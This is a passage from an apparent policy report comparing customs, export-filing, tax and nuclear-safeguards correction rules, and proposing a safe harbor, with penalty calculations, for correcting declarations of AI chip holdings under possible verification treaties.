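It is more encouraging that a diverted shipment usually passes through several companies. A distributor in Singapore or Malaysia that depends on American suppliers therefore has a real reason to confess before its partner does. But companies will race to confess only if the United States can punish them, so the cartel results apply best to established manufacturers and distributors, and hardly at all to a smuggling ring whose members are all out of reach.

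The main difference between chip exports and the other fields is that the harm is harder to reverse. A tax evader who confesses after five years can repay nearly everything the treasury lost, so a late confession is still worth having. If a company admits after five years that it sent AI servers to a weapons laboratory, the laboratory has already used them in its work. An export agency therefore has more reason than a tax authority to reward early reports, and less reason to reward late ones.

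## Rules that let filers correct a declaration

A correction replaces a wrong statement with a right one, whatever caused the error. The same document can also be a confession, which admits that the filer broke a rule. Suppose an export filing names a Malaysian reseller as the recipient of servers that went to a laboratory in China. When the exporter corrects the filing to name the laboratory, it also confesses to an unlicensed export.

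In most disclosures of serious export violations, a firm admits to a shipment it should not have made. Customs, tax and trade-statistics agencies deal mainly with statements that turn out to be wrong, so their rules are a closer model for compute declarations. Nuclear inspectors also have to deal with incorrect statements, in their case from governments.

### What importers pay for a wrong customs declaration

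Under the U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties*, an importer breaks the law if, through negligence, gross negligence or fraud, it brings in goods using a material false statement or omission. A clerical error or mistake of fact is not a violation unless it is part of a pattern of negligence.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Customs Regulations, Guidelines for the Imposition and Mitigation of Penalties* (2012) draws the lines between these categories:

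- A clerical error is a slip in arithmetic or copying.
- A mistake of fact is a sincere false belief that reasonable checking would not have prevented.
- Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care.
- Gross negligence means knowing the relevant facts, or wantonly disregarding them, and being indifferent to one's legal duties.
- Fraud means making the false statement knowingly, which customs must establish by clear and convincing evidence.

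An importer that reports a violation before customs opens a formal investigation, or without knowing that one has begun, makes a "prior disclosure". Its penalty then has a fixed ceiling. Suppose an importer enters servers under the wrong tariff code and pays $100,000 too little duty. The servers are worth $2 million on the American market. The penalties, on top of the missing duty, would be:

| Cause of the error | Highest penalty allowed | Usual penalty if customs finds it | Penalty after prior disclosure |
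|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical error | None | None | None |
| Negligence | $200,000 | $50,000 to $200,000 | Interest, about $10,000 |
| Gross negligence | $400,000 | $250,000 to $400,000 | Interest, about $10,000 |
| Fraud | $2 million | $500,000 to $800,000 | $100,000 |

The interest figure assumes two years of simple interest at 5 percent. The usual penalties come from the 2012 guidelines, which also allow customs to impose higher ones in egregious fraud cases.

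An importer that commits any of these violations must also pay the missing duty, whether or not customs imposes a penalty. After disclosure, the negligent importer therefore pays about $110,000 in all and the fraudulent one $200,000. (A clerical error is not a violation, so this particular provision does not reach it, but customs can still correct the bill before it makes the duty final.)

An importer that stays silent and escapes notice keeps the $100,000 it owes in duty, so the duty is a cost of disclosing. Under the usual penalties, a fraudulent importer is better off disclosing if it puts the chance of discovery above a threshold of between 22 and 33 percent, while the threshold for a negligent importer is between 37 and 73 percent. Customs penalizes negligence less severely than fraud, but the negligent importer has a weaker financial reason to disclose because disclosure cuts its total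 bill, including the duty, by a smaller proportion.

This problem does not arise when the false statement cost the government no duty, as when an importer misstates the origin of duty-free goods. An importer that discloses a negligent or grossly negligent error of this kind pays nothing, so any chance of discovery is reason enough to disclose. Without disclosure, the penalty could reach 20 percent of the goods' dutiable value for negligence and 40 percent for gross negligence. An importer that discloses fraud still pays 10 percent of that value, compared with a usual 50 to 80 percent if customs finds the fraud. A wrong chip count would normally cost the government no duty either, so these figures are the more relevant ones for compute declarations.

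### An investigation the importer does not know about

Customs will accept a disclosure even after its investigation has begun, provided the importer did not know. BIS's prior-knowledge bar has no such exception.

The importer has to prove that it did not know of a formal investigation into the violation. According to eCFR's *Prior disclosure*, customs presumes that the importer knew if, for example, an agent had already asked it about that type of violation, requested specific records relating to the violation or seized the goods. The importer can rebut the presumption with evidence.

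For this purpose, an investigation begins on the date customs records in writing that it learned something suggesting a possible violation. That is a low threshold, and customs sets the date itself. But if customs rejects a disclosure as late and seeks a penalty, it must give the importer a copy of a document showing that the investigation had begun. The BIS disclosure rule gives exporters no comparable assurance.

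An importer can disclose orally but normally has to confirm in writing within ten days. It has to identify the goods and the imports, explain what was false and how it happened, and supply the correct information. The importer gets 30 days to provide anything it does not yet know, and can ask for more time. It can also estimate the lost duty from a statistical sample if customs approves the method. If it doesn't pay the duty that customs finally calculates, it loses the benefit of the disclosure. The benefit also doesn't cover violations that the importer leaves out and customs finds while checking the rest.

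These rules give an importer more certainty than BIS gives an exporter, but they do little to punish delay. An importer that discovered a negligent error three years ago can disclose it today and pay only interest. The interest grows a little each year, and the importer risks losing the discount only if customs makes contact first. But it cannot safely repeat the error. Once a manager knows that a tariff code is wrong, for example, further imports under that code start to look grossly negligent or fraudulent.

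Congress went further for some trade agreements and created a safe harbor. An importer that wrongly claims a lower tariff under the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada faces no penalty under this law if it promptly corrects its declaration and pays the duty. The statute does not expressly exclude fraud, but it leaves the details to regulations. For similar claims under the agreements with Singapore and Australia, any deadline the Treasury sets for corrections must be at least a year after the wrong claim.

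The same law has a separate rule for statements that were true when made but later became wrong. For example, an American exporter may certify a product's North American origin and then change suppliers. It commits no violation if it promptly notifies everyone to whom it gave the certificate. If the certificate was wrong from the start, the exporter avoids a penalty by giving notice promptly after it has reason to believe so. The time for giving notice therefore runs from when the exporter should have recognized the error, which makes it harder for managers to benefit from ignoring signs of one.

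### Correcting an export filing

Most exports worth more than $2,500 require an Electronic Export Information filing in the government's Automated Export System. The filing includes the goods' description, quantity, value and recipient. The Census Bureau, which compiles trade statistics, writes the filing rules, while customs and BIS use the data for enforcement.

According to CustomsMobile's *Transmitting and correcting Electronic Export Information*, filers must submit any change as soon as they learn of it, and failure to correct a filing is itself a violation. If the system rejects a filing that is due before departure, the filer must fix it before the goods leave, but if the system accepts a filing with a warning, the filer has four days to correct it.

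An exporter that corrects a declaration can still be penalized for the original mistake. If a server maker reports 80 servers and ships 88, it must correct the figure as soon as it notices the error, but it has still filed false information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *False or fraudulent reporting on or misuse of the Automated Export System* (2018) set a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for filing false information, and up to five years in prison for doing so knowingly. It also treated any record filed more than ten days late as never filed, even if the government had not noticed.

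In practice the civil penalties can be far lower. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Guidelines for the Imposition and Mitigation of Civil Penalties* (2008) suggest $500 to $2,500 for a first filing with incorrect information, and allow officers to send a warning letter or offer training instead. The range rises with each recorded offense, to between $2,000 and $10,000 for the fourth. Offenses more than three years old do not count. Voluntary disclosure is the only listed mitigating factor labeled "extraordinary".

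For a disclosure to count toward a reduced penalty, the exporter must correct the record in the export system and send the Census Bureau an account of what went wrong, when and how it happened, and who was involved. The Census Bureau recommends reviewing the previous five years. Its disclosure rule has the same prior-knowledge bar as BIS's, but the version before the 2025 amendments set no deadline for the full account.

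The Census Bureau wants corrections because, as its guidance explains, they feed into annual revisions of the published trade figures. A statistics agency benefits from an accurate number even if it arrives late and nobody is to blame, which is a reason to make correction easy. But the same report may also reach investigators. Until September 2025 the bureau had to pass disclosures to customs, homeland security investigators and BIS. Under its *Foreign Trade Regulations (FTR)* (2025), it can now choose whether to do so. The amended rule also bars foreign buyers and their lawyers from making disclosures, even though foreign buyers sometimes arrange the export themselves.

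If an exporter's only violation was a filing error, BIS lets it keep dealing with the goods without special permission once it has notified BIS and corrected the record with the Census Bureau. If the true facts reveal another violation, such as the lack of a required license, the exporter needs permission as usual.

### Amending a tax return

A corrected tax return that spares the taxpayer an accuracy penalty is called a "qualified amended return". The penalty depends on the underpayment, which eCFR's *Underpayment* defines as

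Underpayment = W − (X + Y − Z),

where W is the correct tax, X is the tax shown on the return, Y is tax the authorities had already assessed or collected separately, and Z is any rebate. In one of the regulation's examples, the correct tax is $25,500 and the return shows $18,000, with nothing for Y or Z, so the underpayment is $7,500. If the taxpayer reports the other $7,500 on a qualified amended return, the law treats it as part of the original return. X rises to $25,500 and the underpayment falls to zero. The extra tax does not count toward X if it relates to a fraudulent position on the original return.

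The deadline for correcting a return is normally when the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) contacts the taxpayer about an audit, but it can come earlier, without notice to the taxpayer. This happens if the IRS contacts the promoter of a tax shelter the taxpayer used, contacts a partnership whose income appears on the return, or serves a "John Doe" summons, which demands records about a group of people the IRS cannot yet name.

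In the regulation's example, the IRS served a summons on a credit card company on November 30, 2003, for the names of Americans with cards from certain offshore banks. Six months later, a cardholder amended a 2002 return before the IRS had made contact, but the amendment came too late to qualify. The cardholder's later amendment for 2003 also came too late, even though the summons did not cover that year, because the benefits came from the same type of activity. Someone who first got such a card in 2003 could still file a qualifying amendment, because the summons did not describe that person.

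These third-party cut-offs address the warehouse-raid problem in the two-year example. A taxpayer cannot wait until they hear that the IRS is questioning their bank and then claim the discount. However, someone who made an honest mistake may also lose the discount without warning. The customs rule instead favors the person who did not know about the investigation.

Like customs, the IRS looks at the taxpayer's state of mind when filing the original return. A taxpayer who finds an innocent error, does nothing for two years and amends the day before the IRS contacts them still qualifies. The regulation does not require taxpayers to amend when they find an error, or to do so promptly.

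### South Korea's report to nuclear inspectors

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, governments of states without nuclear weapons also make declarations. They declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nobody diverts it to weapons. South Korea's agreement with the IAEA took effect in 1975. In February 2004, the country brought into force an Additional Protocol, which required it to declare more of its nuclear work and gave inspectors wider powers, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program* explains.

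On August 23, 2004, in connection with its first declaration under the Protocol, South Korea told the IAEA about experiments it had never reported (IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004)). Scientists had used lasers to enrich uranium, a process that can produce material for a bomb. The amount was only about 200 milligrams, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *South Korea violated NPT over AVLIS research*. The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge in 2000, according to the IAEA's first public statement (2004).

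The Protocol could have prompted South Korea to disclose the experiments in two ways. South Korea had to prepare a fuller declaration, which may have brought the experiments to the government's attention, and it faced inspectors with more power to find them. The timing of the disclosure is consistent with either explanation.

Dawn's *South Korea made near bomb-grade uranium* reports that South Korea had refused inspectors' repeated requests to take samples at some facilities. It had also separated plutonium, the other main bomb material, in 1982. By Dawn's account, it admitted this only in March 2003, after the IAEA had found plutonium particles and repeatedly asked about them. That admission would have come too late to count as voluntary under OFAC's definition. South Korea's report of its enrichment work is more likely to count, unless inspectors already had evidence of that work.

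It is also unclear whose knowledge should count. The Irish Times' *South Korea made close to bomb-grade uranium* cites a senior diplomat who said that the head of the state research institute had authorized the enrichment and knew about the plutonium work. Even if the government really did not know and was correcting a declaration that its own scientists had made false, the same report was a late confession for the institute's head, a senior government scientist. A large company could face the same question if its data-center managers knew about undeclared chips but its board did not.

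In September the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, called South Korea's failure to report the experiments "a matter of serious concern". Some diplomats thought the IAEA's board might have to refer the country to the UN Security Council. In November the board agreed that the failure was serious, but noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing indicated the experiments had continued. It welcomed South Korea's corrective actions (IAEA (2004)) and did not refer the case.

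Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) argues that the IAEA board was far too mild with South Korea. The country had carried out at least ten secret enrichment experiments between 1993 and 2000, converted uranium at a secret facility and extracted plutonium. The article compares South Korea's case with that of Iran, which the IAEA continued to investigate. South Korea used 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium in its unreported enrichment experiments and Iran used 8 kilograms in similar work, so the IAEA seems to have treated the two countries more differently than their conduct warranted.

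The board's decision not to refer the case can be defended on the facts it listed: the amounts were small, there was no sign of continuing work, and the state was now correcting its record. The amount of uranium is also too narrow a basis for comparing two countries, since a state can use very little in experiments while building plants to enrich far more. And a referral could have discouraged other governments from including old experiments in their first declarations under the Protocol.

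That last argument is strong for the enrichment work, which South Korea reported as it filed its new declaration. It is much weaker for the plutonium, which South Korea admitted only under questioning, and for the refused samples. The board responded to all of this together, so it gave up the chance to treat the enrichment disclosure more favorably than the rest.

### How the rules differ

| | Customs prior disclosure | Export filings | Amended tax return | Nuclear declarations |
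|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the filer correct? | Not under the disclosure rule | Yes, as soon as it knows | Not under the amendment rule | Yes |
| When is it too late for leniency? | When the filer knows of an investigation | When an agency has the information and has opened an inquiry | At IRS contact, sometimes with a third party | No fixed point |
| Does intent matter? | Yes, fraud costs more | Yes, knowing falsehood is a crime | Yes, fraud gets no relief | At the board's discretion |
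| What does the filer still owe? | Duty, plus interest or a reduced penalty | A corrected record, and possibly a small fine | Tax and interest | Full records and access for inspectors |
| Do repeated errors count against it? | Yes, if they show negligence or follow an earlier finding of fault | Yes, for three years | No rule on repeats | At the board's discretion |

The most important difference is in how the rules treat a filer that makes an honest mistake, discovers it and says nothing. Customs and the IRS judge the original statement, so the filer can still correct it cheaply years later, provided it acts before they end the opportunity to do so. Under the export-filing rules, the silence is a separate violation. The trade-agreement rules have a similar effect because they withhold relief from anyone who does not act promptly.

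Rules for repeated errors are harder to get right. A filer that audits itself every month will find more mistakes than one that never looks, and the export-filing guidelines do not exempt disclosed errors from the count that raises later fines. Customs handles at least one common case better. If a computer copies a clerical error into hundreds of declarations, customs does not generally treat the repetition as negligence. But if customs points out the error and the importer fails to fix it, the importer may be in violation.

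## A safe harbor for correcting AI compute declarations

No international agreement in force appears to require states or companies to declare the AI chips they hold, so there are no real corrections to study yet. The nearest American equivalent dates from November 2026, when BIS began requiring reports on some exports of advanced chips. Researchers have proposed much broader declarations.

### Reports under the November 2026 rule

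Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). They don't need one if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and they meet certain reporting requirements. Whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must file the reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

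The reports cover the names, addresses and telephone numbers of every party and its ultimate parent, the final destination, and the chips' classification number, product name and processing performance, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、先端AIチップの「遠隔利用」を輸出規制に 中国系企業に計算力を貸す海外拠点は許可制* (2026). The article also says BIS expects about 970 more reports a year, taking 440 hours in all. That is about 27 minutes each, enough to fill in a form but not to investigate who owns the buyer, which exporters are separately expected to do under the rule.

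Some of these reports will be wrong, and some errors could have far worse consequences than others. A wrong telephone number is a clerical error, but an exporter might report a Singapore buyer as American-owned and then learn that the buyer's parent had sold it to a Chinese group a month before the shipment. The exporter has to tell BIS under the general duty to update its statements, and the correction would also disclose an unlicensed export. The consequences would be more serious still if BIS decided that any faulty report failed the condition for the exemption. A paperwork error on $10 million of servers could then carry a base penalty of up to $5 million, even after disclosure. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, so exporters still have time to press BIS for clear terms on corrections.

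These reports describe shipments, while a compute declaration would describe holdings, which keep changing after delivery. BIS already asks for some information that can change after delivery, such as who uses the chips remotely, and a cloud provider's customer list can be out of date within a week. Its January 2026 rule requires applicants for certain chip licenses to list remote users who are located, or whose parent companies are located, in China or seven other places (Federal Register, 2026).

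Other governments may go further. Malaysia said on November 12 that it was considering a law to oversee data-center operations and the use of high-performance chips, according to Reuters, as cited by 박 (2026) in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*.

### Proposals for compute declarations

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a hypothetical treaty under which states would have to tell an international organization the locations, specifications and identifying numbers of their advanced AI chips, and update this information regularly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that governments require large computing providers to report the locations of their AI data centers to a domestic regulator. Governments could do this on their own, and inspections would help ensure that the reports were accurate.

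*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would make reporting clusters of chips mandatory. Governments would compare the reports with supply-chain records, satellite images and electricity data. At declared sites, inspectors could check chip identifiers, read activity logs and look for signs of tampering, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024).

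*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Seven include a registry of chip locations, six include challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand access to a site they have doubts about, and five include reports on how declarers use their computing power. The paper sorts the proposed measures into 34 kinds, none of which concerns amending a declaration. That is weak evidence that the proposals themselves lack rules for amendments, because the comparison deliberately leaves out penalties and institutions. Still, nobody appears to have published a detailed safe harbor for correcting compute declarations. No government has tried the designs and figures that follow, which adapt export, customs, tax and pollution rules to this purpose.

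### When inspectors may already have the evidence

A company that declares too few chips can't assume that the government knows nothing about it, as a company that exports chips illegally often can, because inspectors would be collecting evidence about everyone's chips all the time.

Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips but holds 112,000. Satellite images might reveal the other 12,000, depending on where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, the power that roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need. In a separate building, 12,000 chips would need about 12 megawatts, so inspectors would probably notice them. Three buildings of 4,000 chips each might escape notice. If the chips were inside the declared data center, inspectors could see the building in satellite images but could hardly count the chips in it.

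Sales records would reveal more. The research group Epoch AI traced about 78 percent of the world's leading AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that own them. But it has identified the facilities that house the chips for only 15 percent, partly because it looked only for large facilities. An inspectorate could therefore know roughly how many chips a company bought without knowing where most of them went.

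This makes it hard to say when a correction comes too late to be voluntary. If an inspectorate applied OFAC's discovery test to satellite images that nobody had examined, almost every correction would be too late. BIS's test suits declarations better, because under it a correction is too late only if an inquiry has also begun. But an inspectorate that compares every declaration with sales records could claim to have an inquiry open on everyone.

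A better cut-off would be the date inspectors record a specific discrepancy in that company's declaration in writing. Customs has to show importers such a record when it rejects a disclosure as late, but an inspectorate that relied on secret intelligence would be reluctant to show its own. It could instead deposit a sealed, dated note with a neutral third party, who could later confirm the date without revealing how the inspectors knew.

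The safe harbor would also have to specify which agencies' prior knowledge of an error would disqualify a company from protection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) allows for the verifier to be either a government agency or an international one. If both kinds collect evidence, a company could lose its protection because an agency it has never dealt with already had evidence of the error.

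A treaty that obliged states to keep their declarations up to date would make every correction compulsory. If the treaty also denied credit for compulsory reports, as the Justice Department does, a safe harbor would cover no corrections. Compute declarations could instead follow the rule for North American certificates of origin, which exempts anyone who corrects a certificate promptly from penalties.

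### A penalty without a sale

A company that undercounts its chips may have bought them legally, so an inspectorate would have no illegal transaction from which to calculate a penalty.

The simplest substitute is the price of the undeclared chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, 12,000 chips would cost $360 million. But the penalty would be the same after 20 days as after 14 months, so the company would have no reason to hurry.

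An inspectorate could instead base the penalty on how long the chips went undeclared. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip, the penalty for 12,000 chips would come to $11.5 million for 20 days and about $245 million for 14 months. It would grow with each day of delay, and inspectors could calculate it without knowing what the company used the chips for. Its weakness is that it treats all use as equally harmful, so a company that left its chips in crates for a year would owe as much as one that used the same number to train a forbidden model.

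Electricity bills could help distinguish those cases. The chips would use about 120 gigawatt-hours if they ran continuously for 14 months, and almost nothing if they stayed in crates. The company could earn a lower rate by proving that the chips were idle.

### When a state declares for its companies

Under many of the proposals, a company would report to its government, which would then report to other governments or an international body. One mistake by the company would therefore produce two wrong declarations and might need two corrections.

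A company that misled its government should face the penalty. The government should answer for its own failures, such as not checking the figures or delaying the correction. A deadline could enforce this. The government might have 15 days to pass on a company's correction, and lose its own protection if it took longer. Without a deadline, officials could hold back an embarrassing correction until inspectors came close to finding the chips.

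A government may also want to protect a favored company by presenting the company's deliberate concealment as the government's own clerical error. South Korea's enrichment experiments showed how hard it can be to separate what a government knew from what its scientists knew. The treaty could deal with the clearest cases by treating the managers of state-owned data centers as part of the government. For private companies, inspectors would need to see the company's original report as well as the government's summary of it.

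An international body usually can't fine a state, but governments have other means of pressure. In the November 2026 rule, the Commerce Department says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, require new licenses for exports of advanced chips to them, or downgrade their status in the export-control system. These measures may work against countries that rely on American trade and chips, but they would put little pressure on the United States, which would presumably have to make declarations too.

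A penalty in computing time would apply to every state with chips. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a control regime in which chips that inspectors cannot verify stay switched off, with continuous checks that they remain off, and the same checks could enforce a penalty. A state that failed to declare 12,000 chips for 14 months would owe 5.1 million chip-days and could repay them by switching off all 112,000 of its chips for about 45 days. If the gap lasted 20 days, it would owe about two days. The state would lose roughly as much computing as it had hidden, and inspectors wouldn't have to put a price on it. However, the state would lose this computing only after using the hidden chips, so the penalty wouldn't cancel any head start it had gained.

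### One gap and three corrections

To compare kinds of leniency, suppose the full penalty for hiding the 12,000 chips is $100 million, no matter when inspectors find them. Before any inspection is announced, the company sees a 20 percent chance that inspectors will announce one. An announced inspection has an 80 percent chance of finding the chips. Without one, there is still a 5 percent chance that a tip or a satellite image will reveal them. The overall chance of discovery is therefore 20 percent before an announcement and 80 percent after one. These probabilities are assumptions, since nobody knows the real ones.

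The company could correct its declaration after 20 days, after 14 months with no inspection pending, or after 14 months on the day after inspectors announce a visit. The inspectorate could offer:

- a flat discount of 50 percent at any time before inspectors find the chips;
- a shrinking discount of 90 percent for 30 days after the declaration and 25 percent after that, ending when inspectors announce a visit;
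- full immunity for 30 days after the declaration, and no discount later.

| | After 20 days | After 14 months, no inspection pending | The day after an inspection announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of silence | $20 million | $20 million | $80 million |
| Cost of correcting: flat discount | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Cost of correcting: shrinking discount | $10 million | $75 million | $100 million |
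| Cost of correcting: immunity for 30 days | Nothing | $100 million | $100 million |

Under the flat discount, a company that cares only about its average costs corrects its declaration only on the day after the announcement. The inspectorate would give it a $50 million discount for a correction made after 14 months of silence.

The flat discount can also make concealment profitable. Suppose hiding the chips is worth $15 million to the company. Without leniency, its expected penalty for hiding them would be $20 million, so it would declare them all. With the flat discount, it can plan to confess if inspectors announce a visit, which lowers its expected penalty to $14 million.

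The other two offers produce a correction after 20 days and remove the reward for waiting. But they exclude a company that discovers an honest mistake in the fourteenth month. That company would pay $75 million or $100 million if it corrected the declaration, compared with an average of $20 million if it said nothing.

The inspectorate could solve this by counting the 30 days from when the company first had facts that should have revealed the error, as EPA did in its 1997 guidance. The company would then have to prove when that was. If it faces the full $100 million penalty when inspectors reject its evidence, it will come forward only if it is more than 80 percent sure that they will accept it. Many honest companies would not be that sure inspectors would accept their old delivery records.

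A middle rate would make it easier to decide to come forward. Suppose the penalty is $50 million for a company that corrects before any inspection announcement but can't prove when it learned of the error. A company would then come forward if it were more than 60 percent sure it could prove its case. A company that knew about the chips all along would also come forward if its false records had a better than 60 percent chance of passing. The rule works only if inspectors can tell honest records from false ones well enough that honest companies have more than a 60 percent chance of being believed and dishonest ones have less.

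After an inspection is announced, a small discount achieves most of what a large one would. With 25 percent off, correcting the declaration costs $75 million and staying silent costs an average of $80 million, so the company tells inspectors about all 12,000 chips before they arrive. A company that planned to wait for an announcement before correcting would expect to pay $19 million, still more than the $15 million it gains from hiding the chips. This depends on keeping planned inspections secret until they are announced, because a company that heard of one a day earlier could still claim the middle rate.

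The results also change if the penalty grows with time. At the rental prices above, a company with a flat 50 percent discount would pay about $5.8 million to correct after 20 days. If it waited, it would face a 20 percent chance of a penalty that reached $245 million by the fourteenth month, or about $49 million on average. It would therefore correct early even though the discount never shrinks. But if it had not corrected by the fourteenth month, doing so would cost $122 million, and it would again prefer to stay silent unless inspectors announced a visit.

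### The case for forgiving honest errors

Large chip inventories will contain mistakes. Chips fail and go back to the manufacturer, and replacements arrive under different serial numbers. A data center's owner, its operator and the cloud company renting space in it may each assume that one of the others has declared a rack of servers. A 1 percent error in counting the world's leading AI chips would be about 200,000 chips.

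Definitions will cause errors too. The November 2026 rule adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them work as one. Engineers at the same company could disagree about whether two sites qualify. A declaration that used a similar definition would have the same problem, and a new cable between two buildings could make an accurate declaration wrong.

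Companies that expect punishment for honest mistakes in their declarations have reason not to correct them. Those uncorrected mistakes make deliberate concealment harder to find. Suppose 30 companies have made honest mistakes and two are hiding chips. An inspector who investigates one of these 32 companies at random has a 6 percent chance of picking one that is hiding chips. If 27 of the honest companies correct their declarations, the chance rises to 40 percent. This may be the best argument for a safe harbor, because it holds even if no dishonest company comes forward.

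### Training that nobody can undo

The strongest objection to a safe harbor is that correcting a declaration does not undo what the company did with the undeclared chips. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second. Running at 40 percent of that speed, 12,000 of them would complete about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations in 20 days and 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> in 14 months. If a treaty limited training runs to 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, a 20-day gap in the declarations would do little harm, but during a 14-month gap the company could have trained a forbidden model and copied it to another country. Inspectors could order the company to delete the model, but they could not be sure that it had kept no copy.

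A short window limits the damage, since a company can do much less in 30 days than in 14 months. But 30 days of computing may become enough for dangerous work as training methods improve. Koopmanschap and Barten raise a similar concern that a violation may require less hardware over time. The inspectorate would therefore need the power to shorten the window.

The safe harbor could also cover only the error in the declaration. A company that corrected in time would pay no penalty for leaving out the 12,000 chips, but would face the ordinary penalty if it had used them for a forbidden training run. Companies that had done so would rarely come forward. An inspectorate could accept that, because these are the companies that a safe harbor is most likely to reward wrongly. The greater drawback is that a company that did no forbidden training may also hesitate to come forward, because it worries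 that inspectors will misread its logs.

To qualify for the safe harbor, the company would have to give inspectors access to its chips and to records of the work the chips had done. Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include rerunning declared workloads to test whether they give the results the company reported. This can show that the company did the work it described, but not that it did nothing else. So inspectors would also have to compare the declared work with the chips' total capacity and the electricity they used. If the logged work accounted for only half of the electricity, the company would have to explain the rest or lose its protection.

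Logs from undeclared chips deserve less trust than logs from declared ones, because the company alone controlled them. Records from outsiders, such as the chip seller, power company and server delivery firm, would be more convincing. They would also help an honest company prove when it could have noticed the mistake. Bosch's case suggests that inspectors should also ask for internal messages, since the warnings its sensor subsidiary received would not have appeared in any delivery record.

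Taking away the company's benefit would make planned concealment less attractive, but it can also deter honest companies from correcting their declarations. In the example, suppose the company must surrender the $15 million it gained from the chips, whether it corrects the declaration or inspectors find them. An honest company that qualifies for immunity would pay $15 million to correct the declaration, while staying silent would cost it $23 million on average, so it would still come forward. If the benefit were more than $25 million, it would stay silent. Inspectors may also have no way to value the benefit, particularly if it is a lead over a rival laboratory or state.

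### Using corrections to test the inspectors

A dishonest declarer could use corrections to find out what inspectors know. Suppose it has hidden 4,000 chips in each of three buildings. It corrects its declaration to include one building and waits to see whether inspectors grant leniency. If they refuse because they already knew about that building, the declarer learns that their methods can detect a site of that size, and it can move the chips in the other two. If they grant it, the declarer has some reason to think the other two are safe from detection.

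Inspectors reveal what they already know each time they apply the prior-knowledge bar. An inspectorate could reduce this leak by delaying all leniency decisions until after its next round of inspections, though an honest company would then have to wait months to learn whether it owed a penalty. The inspectorate could also visit every company that files a large correction, whether or not inspectors already knew about the chips, so that a visit doesn't reveal what they knew.

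When inspectors do have to explain a refusal, they could cite the least secret evidence that supports it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that electricity data is generally less sensitive than other intelligence, and so easier to share. Citing a power bill would not reveal whether a satellite or an informant had also found the building.

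Requiring complete corrections would make probing riskier. A senior official would certify that the company had searched all its sites, and the company would lose protection for the first building if inspectors later found that it had knowingly left out the other two. OFAC's rule against materially incomplete disclosures has a similar effect. The certificate should cover only what the company knew after a reasonable search, or honest companies would avoid correcting one error for fear they had missed another.

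### Limits on repeated corrections

Full immunity for corrections made within 30 days would allow a simpler abuse. If declarations are due every quarter, a company could leave out 12,000 chips each time and add them on the twenty-ninth day. It would hide them for 116 days a year, almost a third of the time, without ever paying a penalty.

A limit on the number of penalty-free corrections would stop this, but it would also discourage careful companies from checking their figures often. A better rule would limit repeat errors from the same cause. The company could correct any number of errors from a faulty inventory system without penalty, provided it then repaired the system. If the same fault produced another error in the next declaration, the safe harbor would not apply. The inspectorate could also treat chips that repeatedly disappear and reappear as undeclared for the whole period, which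 would put the burden on the company to explain where they had been.

Any allowance for small errors would have to be a fixed number of chips, set below the amount that could do serious harm. The goal in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* is only to ensure that there are not "many" advanced chips at undeclared locations, so a treaty could ignore gaps of, say, less than 1 percent. But 1 percent of 100,000 chips is 1,000, and about 760 H100s are enough to reach the threshold at which BIS requires a license for remote access by Chinese companies. A company with a million chips could hide 10,000 within the same percentage. A fixed limit would leave the largest companies with the least room for error relative to their size.
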